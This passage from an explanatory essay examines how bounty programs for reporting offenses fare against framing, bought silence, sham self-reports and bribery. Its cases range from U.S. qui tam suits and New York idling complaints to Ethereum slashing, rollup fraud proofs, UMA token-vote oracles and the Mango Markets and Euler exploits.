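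Most of these hunters were prosecuting real violations rather than framing anyone, since the labels were out of date. But the violations did little harm, and Landes and Posner had predicted that private enforcers would prosecute such cases. The possibility of an enormous fine gave manufacturers a reason to settle even when they expected to win. Suppose a company that fights a case will spend $200,000 on legal fees and face a 1 percent chance of a $5 million fine. It would save money on average by settling for anything below $250,000, and the hunter might have spent only a few hundred dollars on the case.

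Congress ended the bounty in September 2011 through the America Invents Act, including for suits already in court. Now only the government can sue for the fine, and a private company can seek compensation only if the false label damaged its ability to compete. Leaving an expired patent number on a product is no longer a violation.

The following table compares the false-marking rules with the other programs.

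| Program | Bounty | Smallest case | Who can bring the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | 15–30% of the recovery | No minimum | The government, or the hunter after government review |
| SEC | 10–30% of the money collected | Sanctions above $1 million | The SEC |
| Antitrust rewards | Up to 30% of the recovery | $1 million | The Justice Department |
| False marking, before September 2011 | 50% of the fine | No minimum | The hunter |
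| New York idling | 25% or 50% of the money collected | No minimum | The city, or the hunter if the city does not issue a summons |

Hunters had been able to claim half of the fine for decades before the flood, so the size of the bounty does not explain it by itself. The 2009 ruling made the potential fine very large in a scheme where evidence was easy to find and hunters could demand a settlement without an official's approval. The False Claims Act also produces very large fines, but the Justice Department sees the evidence first.

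### New York's idling complaints

New York City's idling program resembles the false-marking scheme in some ways. Any resident can collect evidence cheaply, and many violations are minor. Complaints rose from 9,070 in 2019 to 48,979 in 2022, according to the City of New York's *Mayor Adams Calls Out Worst Truck Idling Offenders* (2023). By September 2024 the program had brought more than 170,000 cases to the city's tribunal, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Overview of the Citizens Air Complaint Program* (2024). In the first five months of 2026 they arrived at a pace of roughly 150,000 a year, and the city expects a record.

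Some hunters have turned this into a business. Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2024) describes an engineer, identified only as Wu, who has four subcontractors in India to process his complaints. The growth therefore reflects more organized hunting as well as more hunters, and is not evidence that trucks idle more than before.

A bill introduced in 2024 would have halved the bounty and let the city ban hunters who submitted "false, altered and misleading evidence," according to Streetsblog NYC's *Council Bill Could Chill Citizen Reporting That Dramatically Boosted Idling Enforcement* (2024). Yet there seems to be no public record of a hunter tampering with an idling video. The forgeries that NYC DEP describes in its rules are fake stickers about idling, displayed on vehicles and made to look as though the department had issued them. Hunters can report these vehicles.

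The lack of documented tampering is moderately good evidence that the video rules work, because companies have a strong reason to look for fakes. But they have often been poorly placed to find them. In citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Zach Miller* (2024), a representative of the Trucking Association of New York complained that notices arrived nine months after the alleged violation on average, and hearings took place nine months after that. By then a driver may not remember the stop, and the company may have deleted its location data. The city later agreed to let accused companies watch the videos online, according to Streetsblog NYC's *DEP Will Make Idling Complaint Videos Available Online for Violators* (2024).

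Hunters complain about the delays too, since they wait longer for their money, but slow notices can also earn them more. A hunter who filmed the same truck once a week could submit 39 videos before the company heard about the first. If the company lost every case and paid, the hunter would receive at least $3,400. An earlier warning might persuade the driver to switch off the engine after the first video.

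The bill before the NYC Council would set deadlines for submitting, reviewing and deciding complaints, and create "cure options" for companies. A committee has postponed its decision on the bill. Faster notices would probably reduce idling more than a lower bounty, because they would give companies a chance to change their drivers' behavior.

### Deals and false cases that leave no record

None of these figures can measure how often targets buy silence. A hunter who takes a private payment files no report, so a program with many such deals looks the same in the statistics as a program with few violations.

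Under the three federal programs, a hunter and a guilty company could both profit from these deals if hunters could make them safely. The bounty is at most 30 percent of the fine, so keeping the case quiet leaves them at least 70 percent to share. Buying the silence of four independent witnesses would cost more than the fine if the bounty is 30 percent, but at 10 percent, even ten witnesses would only bring the cost up to the fine. Large frauds often have that many witnesses, but a scheme run by two executives does not.

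The low bounty does protect against sham self-reports. A company that had a confederate report it and collect 30 percent of the fine would gain only if its chance of getting caught was already above 70 percent. An open confession is not much more attractive. The False Claims Act lets courts reduce triple damages to double for a company that confesses promptly and cooperates, which saves it a third of the damages. If fear of the fine were the only motive, a company would confess only when its chance of getting caught was above about 67 percent.

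Successful framing is just as hard to count, because a wrongful conviction appears in the statistics as a recovery. Settlements make the problem worse, because a company that settles a false accusation to avoid triple damages adds to the same total as one that cheated the government. The Justice Department notes that, with some exceptions, the claims in its announced cases are only allegations and nobody has determined liability.

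Random inspections could help with both problems. Auditors could examine a sample of companies that nobody had reported and, if they found many serious frauds, ask which employees had known and whether anyone had paid them. They could also reexamine a sample of settled cases using evidence that the hunter did not supply. These checks would be expensive, and companies that had just settled would have little reason to cooperate. Without them, the record shows at most that few false reports seem to survive screening and later come to light.

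### The constitutional challenge

Qui tam suits also face a constitutional challenge unrelated to false reports. Article II of the U.S. Constitution gives executive power to the President, who must "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed. It also sets out how the government appoints its officers. Critics argue that a hunter who sues on the government's behalf is using executive power without being appointed or answering to the President. Defenders reply that Congress has authorized such suits since the 1790s and that the Justice Department can take over or seek to dismiss any case.

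The Supreme Court's Stevens decision settled whether an uninjured hunter may sue, but left open whether qui tam suits violate Article II. In a 2023 dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas placed these suits in a "constitutional twilight zone." Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the question in a suitable case, as the law firm Seyfarth explains.

In 2024 a federal judge in Florida accepted part of the argument and dismissed a suit by a doctor, Clarissa Zafirov, against Florida Medical Associates, ruling that she was acting as an officer of the United States without having been properly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously overturned that ruling on September 1, 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026), the court sent the case back for the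 judge to consider the two remaining arguments, about the President's executive power and the duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed.

Four other federal appeals courts have upheld the qui tam provisions, and Holland & Knight (2026) expects suits to continue as before for now. But at least two other pending cases raise the issue. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* describes appeals by Janssen, which is contesting the $1.6 billion judgment, and by Healthcare Associates of Texas. Both companies rely mainly on other arguments, so either court could decide its case without ruling on the constitutional question.

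Whether a bounty program is constitutional may depend on how much control the government keeps. In 2011 a federal judge in Ohio struck down the false-marking bounty because the government had almost no power over the suits, and contrasted it with the False Claims Act, which gives the government more control. If the Supreme Court went further and rejected all qui tam suits, hunters could no longer bring cases themselves. The SEC and antitrust programs would probably survive, because their hunters only supply information and the government decides whether to prosecute.

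## Do smart contracts help when a computer can prove the offense?

American reward programs rely on officials and courts to decide whether a report is true, which can take years. For a few offenses, a computer can check the evidence in minutes. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers keep together, each checking every change against the same rules. Some blockchains run *smart contracts*, programs that hold money and pay it out when coded conditions are met. If a potential offender has already deposited money in a smart contract, and the offense leaves evidence that the program can check, the program can take the fine from the deposit and pay the hunter automatically.

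### How Ethereum fines its validators

Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, builds this kind of enforcement into its own rules. It works as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to help run the network as a *validator* deposits at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency.
2. Validators take turns proposing blocks, which are batches of transactions, and vote on each other's blocks. They sign every block and vote with a secret key.
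3. The rules forbid a validator to sign two different blocks for the same turn, or votes that contradict each other. Two such messages prove the offense, because nobody can forge the signatures without the key.
4. A hunter who notices the contradiction sends both messages to the network, and a validator whose turn it is to propose a block includes them.
5. The other validators' software checks the signatures and *slashes* the offender, which means taking part of the deposit and expelling the offender from the network.
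6. The validator who proposed the block receives a reward.

Ethereum's current specification for these amounts, *Electra*, sets the initial penalty and the reward at 1/4,096 of the offender's balance each. On 32 ETH that is about 0.0078 ETH, or $20 at the late-2024 price of $2,560 per ETH. As of late November 2026, the next upgrade had no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

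An offender can recover the whole initial penalty of 0.0078 ETH by running a second validator and reporting the offense when that validator proposes a block. But eth2book's *Slashing*, a guide by Benjamin Edgington, explains that a slashed validator also loses money for about 36 days as if it were missing every vote. With 500,000 validators on the network, this adds about 0.083 ETH, so the self-report recovers about 9 percent of a total loss of roughly 0.091 ETH.

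A further penalty grows with the number of other validators the network slashes at around the same time. Each offender loses a percentage of its balance equal to three times the slashed validators' share of all deposits. If they held 1 percent of the total, each loses 3 percent of its balance, and if they held a third, each loses everything. An attack big enough to threaten the network would cost each offender 32 ETH, and a self-report would recover only 0.02 percent of that, so self-reporting barely weakens deterrence.

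### What a signature cannot prove

Cryptographic proof makes it nearly impossible to frame someone with a false report, so the network doesn't need to penalize false reporters.

Buying silence is also impractical. Validators broadcast their votes to the whole network, and a new proposer takes over every 12 seconds. An offender facing the usual loss of 0.091 ETH could afford to match the reward of 11 proposers, enough for a little over two minutes of silence.

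But a signature proves only which key signed a message, not who used the key or why. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* reports that 414 validators had been slashed by February 2024, all of them, as far as was known, because of operational errors. The usual mistake is to run the same key on two machines, perhaps so that one can take over if the other fails. On September 10, 2025, the network slashed 39 validators after one company made a mistake during maintenance and another accidentally duplicated its setup, according to Unlock Blockchain. eth2book records one deliberate offense, in which a proposer attacked a relay, a service that delivers ready-made blocks to validators.

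Ethereum's slashing has therefore mostly punished accidents. Slashing may still be worthwhile, since the threat of it could be why deliberate offenses are so rare. But with so few deliberate offenses, the system has had little testing on live networks against people trying to exploit it.

A thief who steals a validator's key could also use it to commit an offense and then report it. The $20 reward is too small to make this worthwhile. A large bounty would make stolen keys valuable, and the proof would still identify the victim as the offender.

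### Copied reports

Ethereum's code contains an option to give seven-eighths of the reward to the hunter who found the evidence and one-eighth to the proposer who included it in a block. The network doesn't use this option because, as eth2book explains, a proposer can copy the hunter's report and claim both shares. Instead, the proposer receives the whole reward. A hunter who runs one validator among a million of equal size proposes a block about once every 139 days, so someone else will almost always collect the reward for the evidence.

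Volunteers search for offenses anyway, and the network needs only one volunteer to find each offense. Relying on volunteers is enough when the evidence consists of public messages that software can compare with little computing power. It would work poorly for an expensive investigation.

One way to prevent copying is a *commit-reveal* procedure, in which the hunter files a report in two stages. The hunter first publishes a short code computed from the report and the hunter's identity, which reveals neither. The hunter then publishes the report, and anyone can check that it matches the code. A copier who waits to see the report has missed the first stage. The procedure works best when other people do not already have the evidence.

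### Results that stand unless someone objects

Signatures can prove that a validator contradicted itself, but not that a calculation is wrong, so *optimistic rollups* use a different kind of proof. A rollup processes transactions outside Ethereum, where it is cheaper, and posts the results to Ethereum. Ethereum accepts each result unless someone proves it wrong within a set period, usually a week. A false result could let the person who posted it, the *poster*, steal money that other people keep on the rollup.

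Arbitrum, which runs one of the largest rollups, requires anyone who posts a result to deposit 3,600 ETH. A challenger posts a competing result with its own deposit. The two sides then repeatedly halve the part of the calculation in dispute until one step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. Ethereum runs that step itself to determine which side is right. Each calculation has only one correct answer, so an honest side wins if it can afford to keep responding.

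The deposit also has to discourage people from starting disputes just to cause delay, because a dispute can hold up every withdrawal from the rollup for an extra week. In October 2024 Arbitrum's rollup held about $3.4 billion. A week's interest on that at 5 percent a year is $3.27 million, which is less than the 3,600 ETH deposit was then worth, about $9.2 million.

Arbitrum's current dispute system, BoLD, has let anyone challenge a result since February 2025. A newcomer needs 3,600 ETH to post a competing result and another 634 ETH for the later stages, or about $10.8 million at the 2024 price. Strangers can pool this money through a smart contract, and each contributor can rerun the calculation from public data to see which side will win. The challenger therefore doesn't have to reveal a secret to get funding, as a whistleblower who needs a backer would.

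### The verifier's dilemma

Somebody still has to check the results. Suppose checking one costs $10 and catching a false one earns $100,000. Checking pays only if more than one result in 10,000 is false. If checkers deter all cheating, they earn nothing and stop checking, and then cheating pays again. Computer scientists call this the *verifier's dilemma*.

*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyzes the problem using game theory. According to Arbitrum's summary of the result, when nobody pays checkers to take part, the only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which people choose at random how to act. If checkers receive an incentive to check, a stable outcome in which everyone follows a fixed plan becomes possible.

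A simplified case with one poster and one checker shows why the mixed equilibrium is a problem. Suppose a successful theft earns the poster $90 million and a failed attempt costs a $10 million deposit. If the checker examines 90 percent of results, the poster breaks even on average by cheating. If the poster cheats one time in 10,000, the checker gains nothing by checking more or less often. With a new result every hour, the poster attempts nearly one theft a year, and one attempt in ten succeeds.

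Doubling the deposit would not reduce the number of attempts. The checker would cut back to examining 82 percent of results, so more attempts would succeed. Raising the checker's reward to $1 million would make attempts ten times rarer, because checking would be worthwhile even with less cheating to catch.

Real checkers also have other motives. An exchange that keeps $100 million on the rollup stands to lose far more than the cost of checking. But it would also be safe if someone else checked, so if many parties have a stake, they might all leave the checking to each other.

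### Planted errors and attention tests

One solution is to plant errors for checkers to find. TrueBit, a system for outsourcing calculations from a blockchain, occasionally forces the computers doing the work to post wrong results (Tas, Adler and colleagues, 2022, *Accountable Safety for Rollups*). Checkers who catch these errors earn money even when nobody is trying to cheat.

The rewards for finding planted errors have to cover the cost of all the checking. If ten checkers each spend $10 on every result and share a $10,000 reward, the system must plant an error in one result out of 100. At one result an hour, this would cost users $876,000 a year. The system also has to keep the errors unpredictable, because anyone who knew where they were could tip off an accomplice, who would collect the rewards without checking anything.

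A more serious objection is that one person can pose as many checkers. Someone with ten accounts does the calculation once, for $10, and collects ten shares. Honest checkers then earn less and may quit. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) discusses this problem in systems that pay people to run a rollup's calculations, and calls the number of separate operators who actually run them "execution diversity". A system could discourage fake accounts by reducing the total reward when more checkers claim it, but this would also discourage honest newcomers.

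*Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes fines instead. Its system tests validators at random and fines those who don't answer correctly and on time. The correct answer must differ for each validator, or a lazy one could copy from a diligent one. Even then, someone with many accounts could do the calculation once and answer for all of them. Arbitrum suggests that future versions of BoLD could include such tests, but the current version does not.

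Having more independent checkers also makes it more expensive to buy their silence. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) models an attacker who bribes nodes, the computers watching a system, not to raise an alarm. If the nodes that raise it share a fixed reward and silent ones lose part of a deposit, the total bribe must grow in proportion to the number of nodes. With a $100,000 reward, silencing 20 independent nodes would cost roughly $2 million, just as a guilty lab must pay each witness at least the full bounty. But if one person secretly runs all 20, slightly more than $100,000 may be enough.

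### Cheaters who challenge themselves

Raising the reward for catching a false result attracts checkers, but it also helps a cheater who can collect the reward through a second account. In Lee's *Hollow Victory* (2025), a poster submits a false result. When an honest checker challenges it, the poster also challenges it through an account it controls and makes sure that account wins first. If the winner receives a share α of the deposit, the poster loses only 1 − α of it, the same loss as in a sham self-report, with α in place of β.

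The cheater files the sham challenge only after the fraud has failed, much like a company that waits for a warning. The next table shows how this affects deterrence when the deposit is $10 million, a successful theft earns $90 million, and the chance that nobody notices is 1 percent.

| Share of the deposit paid to the winner | Cheater's loss when caught | Average result of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
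| 1% | $9.9 million | −$8.9 million |
| 50% | $5 million | −$4.05 million |
| 90% | $1 million | −$90,000 |
| 100% | $0 | +$900,000 |

The attempt becomes profitable when the winner's share exceeds about 91 percent. According to Lee, most rollups pay the winner nearly all or most of the deposit.

A cheater doesn't even need an accomplice. Lee describes a smart contract through which the cheater auctions the right to win the challenge. Anyone who loses the auction can expect to earn nothing, so bidders will offer almost the entire reward. If the reward is $9 million and bidders' valuations differ by up to $100,000, a cheater with only two bidders can expect to recover all but about $67,000 of it.

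Lee may overestimate how many people would bid, though the attack works even with two bidders. He assumes that people join if the winner's gain exceeds the cost of taking part, but most bidders lose. With nine bidders, the winner gains $10,000 on average, so each bidder expects only about $1,100 and would stay out if joining cost $2,000.

Lee's smart contract can enforce the terms of the auction, whereas no court would enforce the terms of a sham report. The contract holds the cheater's deposit and gives it to the winning bidder if the cheater breaks the deal. Smart contracts can therefore enforce the corrupt bargain as well as the fine. Lee demonstrates these attacks in a model, not on a live rollup.

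### Why Arbitrum withholds most of the deposit

Arbitrum pays honest defenders 1 percent of the money it confiscates. The rest goes to a treasury controlled by the Arbitrum DAO, which governs the system by vote. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains that a larger automatic reward could make the system less secure, because an attacker can sometimes profit by funding both sides. An attacker who lost 4,234 ETH and had also supplied all the defenders' challenge deposits would recover only about 42 ETH of that loss through the bounty. Arbitrum adds that a large reward would make honest defenders waste resources racing each other to make every move.

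Defenders get their deposits back, and the Arbitrum Foundation reimburses their transaction fees. This makes defending the rollup affordable but gives people little reason to watch it constantly, so Arbitrum depends on those who want to protect their own money.

The foundation calculates the bounty and checks each recipient's identity, and the DAO votes on the payment. These steps make it harder for a cheater to collect the bounty secretly, but they also bring back the human discretion that smart contracts seemed to remove.

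A forum post, *AIP BOLD Security Analysis*, suggests paying honest parties more when a dispute causes less delay. If an attacker challenges itself but delays nobody, returning part of its money does little harm. The attacker's loss would then depend on the damage it caused, but an attacker whose fraud nearly succeeded might lose very little.

### Paying several winners

*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) finds that when only one challenger can win, it is impossible, or possible only to a very limited extent, to ensure both that honest challengers do not lose money and that a cheater loses a substantial part of the deposit.

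If challengers can bid for the first place in a block, competition uses up the reward. Suppose the reward is $100,000, and each challenger spends $1,000 finding the fraud and would need another $500 to prove it. Once they have spent the $1,000, they will bid up to $99,500 to go first, so every challenger, including the winner, ends up about $1,000 poorer. If the system picks the winner at random instead, the reward has to grow with the number of challengers to cover everyone's search costs.

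Lee and colleagues propose dividing the reward among all successful challengers and destroying the rest of the deposit. Suppose the deposit is $1 million and 100 successful challengers each spend $2,000. The system must pay out at least 20 percent of the deposit to cover their costs. If 40 of them work for the cheater, the system can pay out at most 50 percent if the cheater is to lose at least $800,000. Any share between these limits meets both goals.

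The result assumes that the cheater controls fewer than half of the challengers, which a smart contract cannot verify. If the cheater could cheaply add another 100 accounts, it would control 140 of 200, and with a 50 percent payout it would recover $350,000 and lose only $650,000. Destroying half of the deposit is a more dependable protection, because the cheater loses that $500,000 however many accounts it has.

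### Keeping a true report off the blockchain

An honest challenger with conclusive proof must still get it into a block. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who bribes Ethereum's block proposers to leave out the challenger's moves until time runs out. It calculates how long the challenge period must be, given the number of moves and each side's budget.

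This attack is expensive to sustain for a week. If the challenger offers 0.1 ETH to have a move included, the attacker must pay at least that much to each of the 7,200 proposers in a day, or more than 5,000 ETH over the week. The attack is still worth considering when a rollup holds billions of dollars. Berger and colleagues study it only in theory. Ethereum could not slash a proposer for taking the bribe, because leaving out a move does not produce two contradictory signatures.

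## What goes wrong when a smart contract must be told the facts?

Ethereum can check a signature or rerun one step of a calculation, but it cannot verify whether a company dumped waste in a river. A smart contract that pays bounties for reporting such offenses needs an *oracle*, a procedure that supplies it with facts from outside the blockchain.

The oracle can be a single trusted organization. The Associated Press has experimented with writing U.S. election results to Ethereum, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets. A bounty program with such an oracle would have an ordinary adjudicator and automatic payments. Projects that do not want to trust one organization often let the owners of a digital token vote instead.

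### How a token vote works

Polymarket, a large prediction market, sells shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When bettors disagree about what happened, owners of a token called UMA decide. A bounty program could use the same procedure, which UMA describes in its documentation. For a company accused of dumping waste, it would work as follows:

1. The program posts the question, instructions for answering it, a reward, the size of the deposit and a period for objections.
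2. A hunter answers "guilty" and pays the deposit.
3. If nobody objects in time, the smart contract treats the answer as true and returns the deposit with the reward.
4. If the company objects, it pays a deposit too, and the question goes to a vote. Token owners who have locked up (*staked*) their tokens have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 hours to reveal them. More tokens carry more votes.
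5. An answer wins when it has 65 percent of the staked tokens behind it. The losing side of the dispute forfeits its deposit. Voters who chose another answer, or didn't vote, lose some tokens to the majority.

Few questions get as far as a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 answers proposed on Polymarket, or about 1 percent. Many disputes are routine. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that in 54 percent of them, voters decided it was too early to answer.

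Accusations would be harder to settle. The usual deposit for disputing a report is $750, so a company facing a $50 million fine would dispute every report, true or false.

The smart contract rewards voters for agreeing with each other, because it has no way to check which answer is true. The designers hope that voters will settle on the true answer because each expects the others to choose it. Game theorists call an answer chosen for this reason a *Schelling point*. But a voter who expects the majority to choose a wrong answer earns more by choosing it too.

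### When buying the vote pays

Liu and colleagues give a simple test for whether a vote is safe. If G is what an attacker could gain from a wrong result and W is the value of all the staked tokens, the tokens needed to control the vote must be worth at least as much as the gain:

0.65 × W ≥ G

A guilty company facing a $50 million fine saves $50 million if the verdict is "not guilty," so the staked tokens must be worth at least $77 million to make buying control unprofitable. If they are worth only $40 million, the company can buy control for $26 million and end up $24 million better off, even if the tokens become worthless afterward.

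This test assumes that attackers lose all the tokens they vote with. Under UMA's rules, attackers who win the vote keep their tokens and collect penalties from the honest minority. UMA relies on a fall in the token's price to punish them. Withdrawing staked tokens takes a week, and UMA expects the price to drop sharply in that time if voters have plainly lied. Its chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that the token would become worthless if the system were manipulated.

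The protection depends on how far the token's price falls. If it falls by 20 percent, the company's $26 million of tokens lose $5.2 million, far less than the $50 million fine it avoids. With that drop, the staked tokens would have to be worth $385 million to make the attack unprofitable. In practice, buying most of a token's supply would drive up its price, and some owners might refuse to sell.

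Liu and colleagues applied their test to 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions, using the total value of outstanding bets as the possible gain. Only 24 failed, even though this total overstates what most attackers could win, since they would rarely own every losing share. But most of the questions involved modest sums, and a program that punished serious offenses would have many more large cases.

Overlapping large cases make the problem worse because the same tokens secure all of them. If ten companies dispute $50 million fines in the same week, an attacker who controls the vote can sell all ten verdicts and lose the tokens only once. To deter this, the staked tokens would have to be worth $769 million, even if attackers always lost everything they staked.

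### A bribe that need never be paid

An attacker may not have to buy any tokens. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that can cost nothing. Suppose 1,000 voters with equal votes decide by simple majority whether a guilty company is guilty, and everyone in the majority earns a reward, P, of $100. The company promises $101 to each person who votes "not guilty," but only if "guilty" wins. The extra dollar is ε (epsilon), a small amount. One voter's payoffs are as follows.

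| | Most others vote "guilty" | Most others vote "not guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "guilty" | $100 | $0 |
| Vote "not guilty" | $101 | $100 |

Voting "not guilty" pays more whatever the others do. If all the voters reason this way, "not guilty" wins and the company owes them nothing. The company only has to convince them that it would pay, which it can do by locking the money in a smart contract. At most 499 voters can be on the losing side, so locking up about $50,400 is enough.

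Penalizing the minority increases the amount the company must promise. If losing voters forfeit a $10,000 deposit, the company must promise each of them $10,101 and lock up about $5 million. It gets all of this back if the attack succeeds, so large deposits exclude attackers who cannot raise the money but do not make a successful attack more expensive. Secret ballots give little protection if voters reveal their choices afterward, as UMA's voters do, because the smart contract can then use the revealed votes to determine whom to pay.

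The attack assumes that voters care only about the payments in the table. Some would vote honestly anyway, and those who own many tokens would worry about the tokens' price, though small owners have less reason to. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) makes the same argument about bribing the miners who run some blockchains, because each small miner barely affects whether the attack succeeds and most of the harm falls on other people.

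The same reasoning applies to token votes. Suppose 1,000 voters each own $100,000 of tokens, and a false verdict would cut the price by 30 percent, costing each of them $30,000. But if one vote changes the chance of a false verdict by only 1 percentage point, voting dishonestly costs the voter $300 on average. Leaving penalties aside, a $400 bribe is enough, and the company could buy 650 votes for $260,000 while causing $30 million in losses. Spreading the tokens among more people prevents one owner from controlling the result, but it can make the voters cheaper to bribe.

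Bribery through smart contracts is technically practical. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working programs for bribing Ethereum's validators, including one that buys their votes. There seems to be no well-documented case of a p + ε attack on a large oracle, so nobody knows how many voters would accept such a bribe.

### The disputed Ukraine bet

In March 2025, UMA's voters settled a Polymarket question with an answer that the public evidence contradicted. Users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No such agreement existed when someone proposed the answer "yes." Someone else disputed it, but the voters chose "yes."

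Suspicion fell on a wallet (a blockchain account) called BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA tokens and was among the five largest voters. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* estimates that these tokens would have cost more than $2 million. The biggest winner on the bet made only about $55,000, less than the loss from a 3 percent fall in the tokens' value. The wallet's owner had also begun buying more than a year earlier, so they are unlikely to have bought the tokens just to win this bet.

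A post quoted in *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* (2025) attributes 5 million tokens, or 25 percent of the votes, to one person with three accounts. Even that is far below 65 percent, so many other voters must have chosen "yes" too. Another user said that Polymarket clarified the question only after people had submitted their secret votes, and that voters then revealed "yes" votes to avoid a penalty. The evidence for this claim is weak, but if it is true, the penalty for disagreeing helped produce the wrong answer.

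Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification but refused to refund the losers, saying this was not a market failure. CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reports that Polymarket defended the voting process.

### What changed, and what did not

UMA later developed a new version of its oracle, which the security company OpenZeppelin (2025) audited that August. As Nechepurenko explains, the new version can restrict who may propose an answer. This should reduce premature answers, but it does not change who votes in a dispute.

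Voting power is still concentrated. *SoK* found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6 percent of UMA votes and that the top 13 together could reach the 65 percent threshold. Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes* reports that nine wallets cast about half the votes in Polymarket disputes over three years. Voters settled 230 Polymarket contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Briefs' summary of a Bloomberg analysis.

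Some voters also bet on the questions they decide. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. This does not show that those voters changed any outcomes, since some may have held few tokens or voted against their own bets. But UMA does not require voters to step aside when they have bet on the result, as a judge normally would have to.

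Liu and colleagues propose adding a trusted reviewer. Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could pay a deposit to appeal. The reviewer could confiscate the tokens of voters who had supported a false answer, so the attackers' loss would no longer depend on the tokens' market price. The reviewer could compensate the victims but could not reverse the payout.

Their simulations suggest that paying voters to check the evidence would be cheap. If checking costs each voter an average of $4, a total reward of $480 or less attracts enough staked tokens in 99 percent of the cases that pass the safety test. The cost is low partly because a few large voters often own enough tokens between them. The estimate is also for simple public questions, and checking a company's accounts would cost far more than $4.

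### When the question is unclear

An honest voter with all the evidence may still not know the answer. In June 2026, bettors on a $345 million Polymarket contract disagreed about whether an interim agreement announced by the United States and Iran counted as a permanent end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). A year earlier, voters had to decide whether an outfit worn by Ukraine's president was a suit, a question that drew $242 million in trading, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

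Liu and colleagues exclude unclear questions from their safety guarantee, because a reviewer cannot fairly punish voters for a wrong answer when there is no clearly right one. Polymarket often tries to remove the ambiguity later, and Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by the people who created the questions. Bettors may tolerate this, but a bounty program that clarified a rule after someone had acted would punish them under a rule they could not have known.

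Unhappy bettors have also gone to court. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated. If such suits succeed, the token vote will work more like a first hearing than a replacement for a court.

### Mango Markets and the price of a theft

An oracle can also correctly report a number that someone has manipulated. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of MNGO, the token of the trading platform Mango Markets, by buying it on other exchanges. The platform's oracle passed on the inflated price, and Eisenberg withdrew about $110 million in loans against holdings that now looked valuable.

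Mango's token holders then voted for a settlement that let Eisenberg keep about $47 million as a bounty if he returned the rest. They also promised not to seek a criminal investigation, but this did not bind the government. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

In May 2025, a federal judge overturned all these convictions. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* explains that Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and prosecutors had not shown that any essential part of the commodities offenses took place in the New York district where they tried him. The judge also found that Eisenberg had not made the kind of false statement that wire fraud requires. Mango had no terms banning price manipulation or requiring borrowers to repay, according to The Defiant's *US Judge Overturns Avraham Eisenberg’s Convictions*.

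The ruling does not mean that anything a smart contract permits is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge did not apply Mango's rules to Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges. The decision about where to hold the trial also did not settle whether those trades were criminal.

In March 2023, a thief took about $197 million from Euler Finance, a lending platform. Euler offered to let the thief keep 10 percent, then offered $1 million for information leading to an arrest. Over the next three weeks, the thief returned nearly everything. The threat of being hunted may have helped, although one case cannot show how much.

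Settlements like these can make an otherwise unprofitable attack profitable. Suppose a thief who steals $100 million has a 20 percent chance of keeping it and an 80 percent chance of losing it and going to prison, which is as bad as losing $40 million. The theft has an expected value of $20 million − $32 million = −$12 million. If victims reliably let thieves keep 10 percent and nobody prosecutes, the same theft earns $10 million.

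Each victim still has a good reason to settle, because paying $10 million to recover $90 million is better than losing everything. But settlements hurt later victims, whose attackers expect the same terms. They also compete with ordinary bug bounties, because a researcher who could earn $1 million for reporting a flaw might earn ten times as much by exploiting it first. Offering the $10 million in advance for a report would remove that temptation without putting the other $90 million at risk.

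The risk of prosecution reduces the bounty a project needs to offer. If a thief who settles still has a 20 percent chance of going to prison, a $10 million settlement is worth only $2 million on average, and a bounty above $2 million makes reporting the better choice. Mango's promise not to seek an investigation was therefore valuable to Eisenberg, even though the government ignored it.

### The bounty fund as a target

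A smart contract that automatically paid large bounties would have to hold a lot of money, and a flaw in its code could let someone take all of it. AI has made it cheap to look for such flaws. In tests that Anthropic published in December 2025, AI agents examined 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known vulnerabilities and found two flaws that would have let them take $3,694. OpenAI's GPT-5 did this for $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract.

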